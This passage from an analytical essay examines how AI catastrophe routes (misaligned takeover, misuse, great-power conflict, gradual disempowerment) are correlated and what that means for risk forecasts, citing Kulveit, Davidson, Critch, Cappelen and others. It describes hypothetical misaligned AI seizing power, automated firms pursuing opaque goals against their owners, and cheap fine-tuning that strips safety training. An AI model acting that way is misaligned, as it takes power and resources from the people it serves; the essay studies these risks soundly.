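2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people will have less influence of both kinds.
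4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can spread to the rest.
6. If they all drift away from human interests, people will lose control of resources and events, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

The second claim is plausible. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI to one funded by oil, which needs less tax from its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still depends on its citizens' work.

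The third claim is more controversial. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that human wages may disappear but points out that people would still own companies, land and computers. AI could invest for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Wealth would become very concentrated, but humans would still have it. Kulveit replies in *Also very rough response* that property keeps its value only as long as the state is willing to protect it. A colleague adds that people who can still work can live on wages if they lose their savings, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

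Kulveit also doubts that formal power will remain real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how they are spent. Another commenter objects that this history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, since Charles I was executed and later kings gave way partly because they remembered it.

Davidson's strongest objection is that obedient, truthful AI systems would warn presidents and chief executives that they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of these people that they should be able to agree to stop it. Kulveit answers that a government's AI might be loyal to the state as an institution, in which case officials would end up signing whatever it proposed. If it were loyal to the president instead, the country would be heading towards a personal dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials in the first case wouldn't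 notice the problem and change the AI's goals.

The fifth claim could work in the other direction. Davidson wonders why an economy, a culture and a state that all serve people now shouldn't help keep each other that way. Kulveit and colleagues reply that using one to protect another can shift the burden. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job, for example, people keep their income but become dependent on the state. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down. He thinks they underestimate how far people would organise and fight back. He therefore considers a smooth decline less likely, but expects serious social conflict over AI.

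Some people question whether the outcome would be bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, suggests that a peaceful loss of human power could be good, as most people think the decline of the aristocracy was. Davidson likewise thinks it could be a serious mistake not to hand control to AI that was wiser and kinder than people. But nobody can yet be sure which systems meet that description, and people would have no way to correct a mistake after a permanent handover.

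The argument is a convincing reason to expect most people to lose bargaining power, but a weaker one to expect owners and rulers to lose it too. Davidson guesses that humans are about ten times less likely to lose all power to well-aligned AI than to face an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats the loss of human power as the default outcome even if AI does what its users and developers want. The concentration of power that Davidson fears would count as misuse if people deliberately seized power. But he notes that it could also arise through ordinary competition, and for everyone outside the elite, that would be much like erosion.

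### Production webs

Critch's essay describes how competition could lead companies to hand all their decisions to AI. Companies first use AI to advise managers, then to replace them. Those that hold back lose business. Automated firms in mining, construction and energy begin to trade mostly with each other, because human partners are too slow, until together they can operate without any human input. Critch calls this network of firms a production web. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and people are reluctant to stop them because their goods are so cheap. Eventually the firms use up land, water and air that humans need to survive.

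In another version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up instead of being left behind. The ending is the same each time because the pressure to produce more doesn't depend on who gives way to it first. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and he catches up. Similarly, shutting down one reckless company would leave the rest of the web in place, so Critch wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make individual systems safe.

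It is less clear why the firms would start to harm their owners. A fully automated company could be just as fast and still do what its shareholders wanted, which would include preserving the air and water they need. In Critch's story, the companies' real goals come from opaque neural networks trained for productivity, and those goals turn out to conflict with human survival. So the story involves misalignment as well as erosion, even though no single AI system plans a takeover. A forecaster should count it under only one of the two routes.

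### If the level of delegation were known

A takeover might require delegating only a few tasks to AI, such as writing an AI company's code and guarding its computers, while erosion requires delegation across most of the economy and government. The two kinds of delegation can change separately. A law requiring human approval for decisions in banks and ministries would slow erosion, but it would do little to stop an AI company from letting its models build their successors.

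Suppose a forecaster knows exactly which decisions will be handed to AI, but not whether the systems will be obedient. Whether the two routes are still correlated depends largely on what causes erosion. If obedient and disobedient AI are equally likely to cause it, as Kulveit's side of the debate might suggest, knowing the level of delegation removes the correlation. If erosion depends mainly on misalignment, as Davidson thinks, the routes are still correlated because disobedient AI makes both more likely.

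Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 25% chance of being disobedient and that disobedient AI has a 40% chance of taking over, which makes the chance of a takeover 10%. Suppose the chance of erosion is also 10%. If that chance is the same whether or not AI is obedient, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%, so erosion adds 9 percentage points. If erosion happens only with disobedient AI, its chance in that case must be 40% to keep the overall chance at 10%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 0.25 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 16%, so erosion adds only 6 points. Davidson would probably also put the chance of erosion below 10%, so it would add even less.

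The routes could also affect each other directly. Once people had permanently lost their influence, few might remember how to run a port or a power grid by hand. That would make a takeover easier. As with other triggers, though, it would not raise the chance of at least one catastrophe.

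## Causes that raise one route and lower another

Racing, speed, opacity, weak institutions and delegation mostly make several routes more likely at once, but other causes make one route more likely and another less likely. Suppose Anna and Ben share a car, and each evening one of them drives it while the other takes an unreliable bus. Their lateness is negatively correlated, because if Anna arrives on time, she probably had the car, so Ben is more likely to be late.

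Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the risks of misalignment and misuse could be inversely related, because learning that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic may raise the chance of catastrophic misuse. Both routes depend on whether people can control AI. A system that nobody can control might seize power for itself, but it would also be hard for a dictator to use.

### Whom does an obedient AI obey?

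*Misalignment or misuse?* develops this idea into a dilemma about an AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity. If its goals differ from those its makers intended, it may seize power, because power helps with almost any goal. If it does what its makers want, it will help them gain power if they want it. The philosopher Simon Friederich thinks this second risk follows from what alignment means. A completely aligned system tries to do whatever its operators want, so any success in aligning AI also helps operators who mean harm.

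Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the dilemma is that strict, because there are several kinds of alignment. The trade-off clearly applies to systems that follow instructions and to corrigible systems, which let people correct or redirect them. If a minister wants to use her government's AI to cancel an election, a system that follows her instructions, even as they change, will help her. So will a corrigible system if she controls it. Safety researchers value corrigibility because it lets developers fix a system whose goals have turned out wrong, but a usurper could change the goals just as easily.

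It applies less to a system that adopted the minister's goals when she took office and never updated them. If she has become fond of power since then, the system may refuse to help. Fixed goals make long plots harder, but the system could also become misaligned as people's goals change.

The trade-off need not apply to a system that serves everyone whose interests matter, including the voters, or to one that firmly aims to resist misuse. Better alignment of either kind would make both routes less likely. However, companies have a commercial reason to build assistants that do as they are told, and few customers want an assistant that argues with them.

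Alignment can also be partial. A system that obeyed nine orders out of ten would be a poor basis for a dictatorship, which needs reliable soldiers for decades, but a terrorist might need only one set of instructions for making a virus. Partial alignment could therefore leave the world exposed to both misalignment and misuse. The trade-off with misalignment is probably strongest for attempts to seize power and weaker for terrorism.

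### Alignment methods in the wrong hands

A system that serves everyone is safe from misuse only while nobody can change its goals. Many developers train models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The method works whatever those people prefer, so a government that controlled the developer, or a thief who had stolen the model, could use it to replace good goals with bad ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite evidence that a small amount of extra training can cheaply undo a model's safety training. They also note that the creators of constitutional AI, a variant in which another AI gives the feedback, acknowledged that it would make harmful systems easier to train.

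Several current alignment techniques may increase the chance of catastrophic misuse if they work as intended. This isn't a reason to give up on alignment, since the reduction in takeover risk could easily be larger than the increase in misuse risk.

Some safety work at least partly avoids the trade-off. Robustness research is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable under strange or hostile inputs, which makes the model harder to trick without making it easier to steer. However, a robust system with bad goals would be harder to correct. Control methods limit what a system can do, whatever its goals are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are most hopeful about social measures, such as less racing, outside risk assessments, checks on who is using a model, and legal liability for harm. They call these "uniform improvements" because such measures plausibly reduce one risk without increasing the other.

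Misalignment and misuse can share some causes that move their risks in the same direction and others that move them in opposite directions, and the effects on their correlation can nearly cancel out. Suppose that each route has a 10% chance overall. Alignment research is as likely to succeed as to fail. Success lowers the chance of misalignment by 6 percentage points and raises the chance of misuse by 2, while failure does the reverse. Hard racing is as likely as not, and it raises both chances by 4 points, while its absence lowers both by 4. If the two causes are independent, their effects add up, and nothing else links the routes, the chance that both routes end in catastrophe is 1.04%, compared with 1% if the routes were independent. Preventing the race would still make both routes less likely, which a forecaster who looked only at the correlation could miss.

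### Few hands or many

Policies can create trade-offs too. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), writes that AI poses several dangers to humanity, and that reducing some could make others worse unless people are extremely careful. For example, he thinks democracies need AI-enabled weapons and intelligence tools to defend themselves against autocracies, but worries that democratic governments could turn these tools on their own citizens.

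Some remedies make one route less likely without making another much more likely. Amodei supports requiring firms that make DNA to screen their orders, and cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. Screening would make a biological attack harder without giving anyone much new power.

It is harder to avoid a trade-off when deciding how many people should control powerful AI. Giving control to more people makes it harder for a few of them to seize power, but more likely that a terrorist among them will build a pathogen. Both dangers belong to the misuse route, so I will call the first a power grab and the second scattered misuse.

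Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a proposal to merge Western efforts to build AGI. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and probably more money for security, so criminals would find it harder to steal a model. China might still succeed, because it has more resources than most thieves and would have a stronger motive to steal from a project that looked like an attempt to beat it.

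Merging would also remove rival developers, leaving few outsiders with the expertise to notice if someone secretly trained the project's AI to be loyal to him. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the rest of the world, and it would work more closely with the US government. A law could limit its powers or let many companies adapt and sell its models. But the people running the project could later ignore those rules, whereas competing companies have to offer good products to survive.

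Forethought thinks that merging Western AI projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but is very unsure. It is unclear whether merging would make a takeover by misaligned AI more or less likely, since it would end the race between Western companies but might provoke a more intense one with China. The forum post *AI centralization and the one ring* argues against a single project, but concedes that many separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. If so, spreading AI more widely could increase misalignment as well as misuse by many different actors.

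The most extreme way to spread AI is to let anyone download the models. This helps independent safety researchers and makes a monopoly harder to maintain, but it also lets users remove the safeguards. Intermediate options exist because the number of developers can vary separately from the number of people with unrestricted access. For example, five companies with strong security could monitor each other without giving terrorists access to their best models. They might still race or collude, so they would need a regulator.

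### Slowing down alone

A developer that slows down has more time to make its systems safe, but a less careful rival may overtake it. Suppose a careful company is 12 months ahead of such a rival. It can spend six extra months on safety and still be six months ahead, but if it spends 18, the rival takes the lead and the world has to rely on the rival's precautions. If the rival answers to a dictatorship, a power grab may also become more likely.

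In January 2026, Amodei thought that stopping or substantially slowing AI development was untenable because authoritarian countries would continue it. He wanted to deny China advanced chips so that democracies would have a longer lead and could use the extra time to work on safety. He told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but speeding up leaves less time to be careful.

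Chip restrictions might make misalignment less likely but conflict more likely, because they could give China a reason to start the kind of preventive war that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear.

Caution may also have little effect on the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a ten-to-one American lead in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. It adds that most people who want to pause AI altogether want China to pause too. Fortune (2026) reports that by July, Amodei had joined more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies in asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary.

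Uncertainty about a slowdown can make misalignment and power grabs positively or negatively correlated in a forecast, depending on who would slow down. The correlation may be negative if the forecaster is unsure whether one careful company will slow down alone, but it should be positive if she is unsure whether a treaty will slow everyone down.

### When one disaster prevents another

A catastrophe can also prevent later ones. A nuclear war might wreck the chip factories and data centres that advanced AI depends on, and the survivors of a pandemic caused by AI misuse might ban AI development. The protection could be temporary, since people might rebuild the factories or repeal the ban.

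This makes the routes negatively correlated, but it doesn't change the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the first one still happens.

A forecaster could still make a mistake by misreading an expert's estimate. Suppose misuse has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that ends AI development, and that this could only happen before a misalignment catastrophe. Suppose also that an expert puts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe at 10%. If the expert already accounted for the chance that misuse ends AI development first, the forecaster should add the two figures, for a total of 20%. If the expert assumed that nothing would stop AI development first, the 10% applies only to the remaining 90% of cases, so the total is 19%.

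Near-catastrophes can serve as warnings and so lower the total risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that misuse can lead to strict regulation, and that AI-controlled robots might provoke a stronger reaction than software because physical environments are often more tightly regulated.

If such a warning arrives in time and leads to good rules, all the routes become less likely. Otherwise, they all stay more dangerous. Whether the world gets a useful warning is therefore another shared driver, and uncertainty about it usually makes the routes positively, not negatively, correlated.

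The warning also has to come early enough for slow institutions to act on it. In January, Amodei favoured limited rules at first, and much stronger action only if there was better evidence of imminent danger. Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

Amodei's January essay warns that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. A government that read everyone's messages after an attack might prevent the next one, but it would also learn who its opponents are. Such surveillance would make scattered misuse less likely and a power grab more likely.

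### How much negative correlation adds

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a few organisations end up controlling powerful AI, and a 50% chance that it spreads widely. The table gives invented chances of catastrophe for each case.

| | Power grab | Scattered misuse | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few control AI | 16% | 4% | 19.4% |
| AI spreads widely | 4% | 16% | 19.4% |
| Overall | 10% | 10% | 19.4% |

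In either case, the chance of both catastrophes is 0.16 × 0.04, or 0.64%. Subtracting this from 20%, the sum of the two chances, gives a 19.36% chance of at least one. If the two dangers were independent, the chance of both would be 1% and the chance of at least one would be 19%. So a cause that makes one danger four times as likely and the other a quarter as likely raises the chance of at least one catastrophe by only about a third of a percentage point.

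Even the strongest possible negative correlation would add little to the total risk. If a power grab could happen only when a few people controlled AI, and scattered misuse only when it had spread, and these two cases were equally likely, each danger would need a 20% chance in its own case to have a 10% chance overall. The chance of at least one would then be 20%. That is the maximum for two dangers at 10% each, and only 1 point above the 19% they would give if they were independent. The minimum, reached when the two always occur together, is 10%, which is 9 points below the independent figure. Negative correlation adds so little because it raises the total only by making the dangers coincide less often, and independent dangers of this size already coincide only 1% of the time.

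The chance of at least one catastrophe can exceed the independent figure by more when the routes are more likely. Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of succeeding, that takeover can happen only if it fails and catastrophic misuse only if it succeeds, and that each has an 80% chance in that case. Each route then has a 40% chance overall, and the chance of at least one is 80%, compared with 64% if they were independent. The dilemma between misalignment and misuse would matter a great deal to someone this pessimistic.

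For everyone else, these trade-offs matter more for choosing policies than for estimating the total risk. Suppose a government faces a 10% chance of catastrophe from scattered misuse, such as terrorism, and an independent 10% chance of a power grab. To prevent terrorism, it restricts AI to a few companies, which lowers the first chance to 4% but raises the second to 16%. The chance of at least one catastrophe rises slightly, from 19% to 19.4%. If the government notices only the drop in scattered misuse, it will think the total has fallen to 13.6%.

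## What published risk estimates assume about correlation

The last few examples use invented figures because nobody appears to have measured how strongly the four routes are correlated. An insurer can count how often storms and power cuts have happened together, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. We therefore have to rely on people's estimates, and forecasters rarely estimate how likely two routes are to end in catastrophe together. The survey of 272 experts, for example, produced a separate figure for each risk.

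*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was, including misuse. The median estimates were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other scenarios".

These answers can't show whether the scenarios are correlated, because assuming that a catastrophe happens itself creates a correlation. When Anna and Ben travel independently, at least one of them is late on 19 evenings in a hundred. If the host looks only at those 19 evenings, Ben must have been late whenever Anna was on time. The survey also tried to keep its scenarios from overlapping. For example, its misuse scenario excluded misuse during a war that AI had brought about. This makes the scenarios easier to compare but removes some of the overlap needed to measure correlation.

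### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the chance of doom by listing four "survival stories", or ways humanity could avoid it. By doom they mean extinction, near-extinction or a complete loss of human autonomy within the next few thousand years. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, either because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). If it does become that powerful, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable any system that aims to (oversight). Doom happens only if all four stories fail.

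Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of doom by multiplying the chance that the first survival story fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through all four. If each story has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each story 90% gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets 66%. The pessimist's chance of doom is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as the ratio between the two chances of survival, which are 99.99% and 34% and differ only by a factor of about three.

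The formula is correct whether or not the stories are independent, because each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier stories failing. Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless describe the challenges to the four stories as "structurally independent", so someone who answers one still has to answer the other three. A technical plateau looks unlikely because AI has improved quickly and attracts a lot of money and talent. A ban is hard because everyone in a race has a reason to continue. Alignment is hard because AI systems would compete with people for resources and resist human plans to control them. Oversight is hard because it relies on fallible people and switches, which would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years.

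That is a good reason to examine the stories one by one, but it doesn't show that they fail independently. The race makes a ban hard, and it also supplies some of the money that makes a technical plateau unlikely. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, since an AI system in conflict with humanity would be harder to control.

Success in one story can also make another less likely. In one hypothetical case, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

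Their pessimism about oversight depends partly on correlation over time. They argue that small risks build up over the centuries unless they are perfectly correlated. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to 63% over a thousand years if the years are independent. If a forecaster instead thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be always 0.2% or always zero, the average is still 0.1%, but the total is only 43%.

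Cappelen and colleagues don't estimate how likely each form of destruction is, so their figures give no direct information about the four routes. But a plateau would act as a shared driver, because they define a technical plateau as one that rules out destruction by terrorists using AI as well as by misaligned AI. If each of the two plateaus has a 50% chance of working, there is a 25% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. Suppose each of the four routes has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe if such AI arrives, and no chance if it doesn't. Each route then has a 10% chance overall, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 21.8%, compared with 34.4% if the routes were independent.

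### Safeguards that depend on each other

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but objects to putting 50% in every place. If powerful AI is everywhere, the best way to watch it will probably be with other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. He therefore divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. Once alignment has failed, only the second kind can work. If each kind accounted for half of the original 50%, oversight now has a 25% chance, and the chance of doom is

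0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

This is 1.5 times 6.25%, although Grossi describes it as an increase of roughly 33%. He then adds a third kind of oversight, which has also failed by this point because it relies on a ban. That leaves a third of the original 50%, and the chance of doom rises to 10.4%.

These figures depend on dividing the 50% equally between the different kinds of oversight. Grossi acknowledges that this principle is controversial, and dividing oversight more finely would change the answer again. The 50% was also supposed to be the chance that oversight works *after* alignment has failed, so someone who had really imagined that situation would already have allowed for the lack of aligned AI. His warning is still useful, because many people would probably think about oversight in general and give the same number.

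The size of this mistake depends on how alignment and oversight are connected. Suppose both plateaus have failed, and alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of working. The chance that both fail is then anywhere from zero to 50%. With a 25% chance that both plateaus fail, the overall chance of doom is anywhere from zero to 12.5%.

Grossi also points out that trying one safeguard can weaken another. An accident could frighten governments into attempting a ban, and AI research could lose its funding. Powerful AI would still arrive, but more slowly and mostly by improving itself, and the methods for controlling it would be out of date. He compares this to nuclear power, where accidents slowed research that might have produced safer reactors. The chance that oversight works without a ban therefore depends on whether governments tried to introduce one.

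### Missing survival stories

In a commentary in the same journal, Dung, co-author of the many risks argument, discusses survival stories that Cappelen and colleagues partly neglect. He imagines a world with many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned, where none can take over because the others would stop it. Humans may have avoided causing an existential catastrophe so far for a similar reason, since no individual is able to cause one and large groups find it hard to coordinate.

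Cappelen and colleagues mention this possibility and count it as an extreme case of oversight. Dung replies that classifying it this way isn't enough, because someone who estimates the chance of oversight while thinking only of humans with shutdown buttons will underestimate that chance and overestimate the chance of doom.

Grossi shows that adding a fifth story to cover everything nobody has thought of would give an arbitrary result. Giving this story a 50% chance halves the chance of doom from 6.25% to 3.1%. But if it contained four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the chance of doom would fall to 0.4%.

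Dung's solution combines two kinds of list. A list of survival stories tends to overstate the risk because it leaves some out, and a list of ways AI could destroy humanity tends to understate it for the same reason. He treats the first result as an upper limit on the risk and the second as a lower limit. If the lower limit comes out above the upper one, at least one must be wrong. The limits hold only if the estimates on each list are accurate, since one exaggerated disaster story could push the lower limit above the real risk.

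Using the second list requires knowing how the routes are related. Dung says that before adding up the routes' probabilities, one has to adjust each for the routes already counted. If the routes share a cause, the later ones add less to the total, so a forecaster who ignored that cause would set the lower limit on total risk too high.

### Correlated answers about one route

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* looks at misalignment alone, using a version of Carlsmith's six-condition model. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk how likely each condition was if the earlier ones were met. He then drew one answer at random for each condition, usually from six different people, and multiplied the six answers together. Over 5,000 repetitions, the average result was about 9.6%.

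Bates prefers a different kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives only 1.6%. Bates also emphasises that about half of the results were below 3%. That share describes how the results are spread, not the chance of a catastrophe. If a bridge is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of collapsing, its overall chance is 25%, but Bates's method gives 9%.

A commenter suggested comparing the random combinations with the respondents' own answers. When Bates multiplied each person's six answers together, the average was 17.3%, nearly twice the figure for the random combinations.

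To see how this can happen, suppose there are only two conditions, and a pessimist gives each a 90% chance while an optimist gives each 10%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If each answer is instead drawn at random from either person, the four equally likely products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which average 25%. The average falls because random drawing pairs the two high answers less often, and that pair accounts for most of the risk.

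Bates thought that an error of this size didn't matter much when the answers were so uncertain. But 17.3% is probably the better summary of what the respondents believed on average. Each respondent estimated the probability of each condition given the earlier ones, so multiplying one person's answers accounts for any connections that person saw. If the answers were correlated only because some people are gloomier than others, however, one might prefer to remove that effect.

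Bates's gap between 9.6% and 17.3% reflects correlation among six conditions within the misalignment route, so it doesn't show how closely the four routes are correlated. A catastrophe by that route requires all six conditions, and correlation makes it more likely that they all hold. Correlation between routes lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe if each route's own probability stays the same, so applying Bates's gap to that chance would adjust it in the wrong direction.

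The gap also comes from differences between people's answers. If all 42 had given identical answers, there would have been no gap, even if they all believed that racing made all six conditions more likely.

### Variables with several effects

A Bayesian network can include shared causes in a risk estimate. It is a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a point, with arrows leading to it from the quantities that affect it. If arrows lead from racing to both misalignment and misuse, the modeller estimates the chance of each route at each level of racing, and the correlation between the routes follows from those estimates.

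*AI X-Risk Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants* uses a network of this kind and highlights conditional probabilities that earlier work overlooked or left vague. But it covers only misaligned AI, so it can't show how misalignment is related to the other routes.

A diagram doesn't help if it leaves out important links between steps. One interactive version of Carlsmith's model lets users enter their own six estimates or use his reviewers', but it treats the uncertainty in each as independent. Researchers who discussed that model identified several factors that would affect more than one step, including whether someone had already deployed aligned AI for defence, whether there had been warning disasters, and how suddenly AI had improved. Sudden improvement, for example, makes it more likely both that a misaligned system does serious damage and that nobody can stop it.

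A model of all four routes would need to include the effects of speed and warnings on each route, as well as general doubts about long-range forecasting, which affect every estimate.

### How to ask forecasters about dependence

In a full network, five drivers with two states each can combine in 32 ways, so a forecaster would have to estimate 128 probabilities for the four routes. Starting with one driver is much easier because it requires only nine estimates, which are the probability that the driver is in its bad state and the probability of each route in each state.

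In this invented example, a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that by the end of 2035 the United States and China will have no agreement in force that lets inspectors delay the release of an AI model. She then estimates the chance of catastrophe by each route after that date, as the table shows.

| Route | No agreement | Agreement | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 15% | 5% | 11.0% |
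| Misuse | 8% | 4% | 6.4% |
| Conflict | 9% | 3% | 6.6% |
| Erosion | 7% | 5% | 6.2% |
| At least one | 33.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% |

She gave only the first two figures for each route, and the rest are calculated from them. The bottom row uses the same calculation as the two-state driver model. Before seeing the last column, she should also estimate each route's overall chance directly. If she says 20% for misalignment but her other answers imply 11%, she needs to reconsider her estimates.

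If the routes were independent, with the same overall chances, the total would be 27.0%. So the correlation lowers this forecaster's total by only about 0.3 percentage points, even though she thinks misalignment and conflict are three times as likely without an agreement.

The correlation would be strong only if her answers were much more extreme. The next table assumes that each route has a 10% chance overall and can't lead to catastrophe if the driver is good. This gives the strongest correlation that a driver with two states can produce.

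| Chance that the driver is bad | Chance of each route if it is | Highest possible correlation | At least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 0.03 | 33.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.11 | 29.5% |
| 25% | 40% | 0.33 | 21.8% |
| 10% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

A forecaster who gives hard racing a 50% chance therefore can't consistently believe that the presence or absence of hard racing alone makes routes with a 10% chance each strongly correlated. To get a strong correlation, she would need an unlikely bad state in which most routes are probable and a likely good state in which all of them are nearly impossible. If she gave each route a 40% chance instead, the correlation could be much stronger, up to 0.67 with the same 50% chance of hard racing.

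Combining answers from several forecasters brings back the problem in Bates's survey, because general pessimism can look like correlation. Suppose Clara gives every route an 18% chance and David gives every route 2%, and both think the agreement would have no effect. Their answers for misalignment and misuse rise and fall together, but neither has said that the routes share a cause. To find out how much they think the agreement matters, an interviewer should compare each forecaster's answers with the agreement in place to the same forecaster's answers without it.

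A joint forecast should average each person's overall chance of at least one catastrophe, which is 54.8% for Clara and 7.8% for David, giving 31.3%. Averaging their answers route by route first would give 10% for each route and a total of 34.4%. This total is higher because the calculation leaves out that Clara is more pessimistic than David about all four routes.

A driver's state can also be vague, as "hard racing" is. A question about a dated agreement is clearer, but it can miss some of what matters, since companies might race despite the agreement. The interviewer can check for this by asking the forecaster to suppose that there is no agreement and that misuse has ended in catastrophe. If her estimate for misalignment rises from 15% to 25%, she thinks something besides the agreement connects the two routes, and multiplying within each state will overstate the total.

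The wording of the question also matters, as it does for Ord's estimate about great-power war, because a forecaster who heard of an agreement would learn about more than the agreement. To estimate the total risk, the interviewer should ask what she would expect if she learned of the agreement. A government deciding whether to negotiate one should instead ask how much difference the agreement itself would make.

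## Whether shared causes weaken the argument from many routes

In most of these examples, a shared cause lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, though often by less than one might expect. A critic of the disjunctive case could turn this into an objection:

1. The four routes share drivers, such as racing and weak institutions.
2. Those drivers account for most of what makes each route likely or unlikely.
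3. So once a forecaster has counted one route, the others add little.
4. So the disjunctive case overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe.

The first premise has good support, although the links are uneven. Weak institutions plausibly affect all four routes, while opacity matters mainly for misalignment, and racing does little to cause erosion. The argument's first problem is the word "most" in the second premise.

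### Two meanings of "most"

The other routes can add substantial risk even when most catastrophes happen while the driver is bad. In the moderate version of the two-state model, 85% of misalignment catastrophes happen in the bad state, but the other three routes still add 16 percentage points to the 10 from misalignment. The weaker driver, which triples the risk from every route from 5% to 15% and is bad half the time, is an even clearer example. Three-quarters of all catastrophes happen in its bad state, yet it lowers the total risk by only about one point compared with independent routes.

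The other routes add little only if we can predict fairly reliably from the driver's state whether a catastrophe will happen. When the routes are equally likely and the driver affects them equally, the correlation r measures this, because it equals the share of the variance in each route's outcome that the driver explains. That share is 3% for the weaker driver, 21% in the moderate version and 64% in the strong one. The moderate figure is low because each route has a 66% chance of not ending in catastrophe even when the driver is bad, so much still depends on luck and on facts peculiar to that route.

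The evidence suggests that racing, speed and weak institutions make catastrophes more likely. This supports the second premise only in its weaker sense, but the third premise depends on the stronger sense.

Some routes also seem to depend heavily on facts specific to them. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives different reasons for worrying about several ways AI could turn out badly. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because even a small charity could afford an AI system to keep its software up to date. He is less sure about biological weapons. He thinks a lot depends, for misalignment, on whether the problem grows or shrinks as AI systems help to build their successors. He worries about dictatorship partly because legislatures and courts have been slower than the executive to adopt AI. A forecaster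 could learn the answer to one of these questions and still know little about the others. However, Barak wasn't looking for common causes, and anyone who discusses scenarios one at a time will tend to notice what is special about each.

Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be through what he calls a "hot mess", in which many things go wrong and nobody can point to a single event or cause. This helps the critic's case because a hot mess might involve some misuse, erosion and misalignment, and a forecaster who included it in her estimate for each route would count one catastrophe three times.

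The critic is right that treating the four routes as independent will usually overstate the total. But the disjunctive case's conclusion is only that catastrophe by some route is much more likely than by any single one. That is still true in the moderate version, where the total is 26.1% and each route has a 10% chance. It is more doubtful in the strong version, where the total is 17%. The claim that doubts about one route leave the others about as likely as before does clearly fail.

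### Soares on what has to go right

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded to a version of this objection in 2022. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, from misalignment alone. He lists 16 things that need to go right. For example, governments have to avoid obstructing a group that could use AGI to make the world safe. Alignment researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of their work before they have an AGI to study. The company that builds the first AGI has to tell real solutions from fake ones, probably under great pressure to hurry. Soares thinks humanity needs nearly all of these things, so almost any one of them going wrong could be enough for ruin.

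He leaves misuse out of his estimate because he would be fairly optimistic about the people in charge if they had managed all of the above. This reasoning relies on a shared cause, since solving alignment would be evidence that those people were competent, and competent people would probably deal with misuse too.

Soares anticipates the objection that he can't multiply the chances of all these successes, because they are probably correlated. He agrees that they are, especially through humanity's general competence, which is also the link Christiano described. Survival is therefore more likely than the product of those chances. He says that adding more problems to the list can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

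Some invented figures show why this concession changes his conclusion so little. Suppose each of the 16 things has an 80% chance of going right. If they are independent, the chance that they all go right is 2.8%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that humanity is very competent. If it is, each thing has a 99% chance of going right, and if it isn't, each has a 79% chance. Each still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all 16 go right is now 6.4%. Correlation has more than doubled the chance of survival, but the chance of ruin is still almost 94%.

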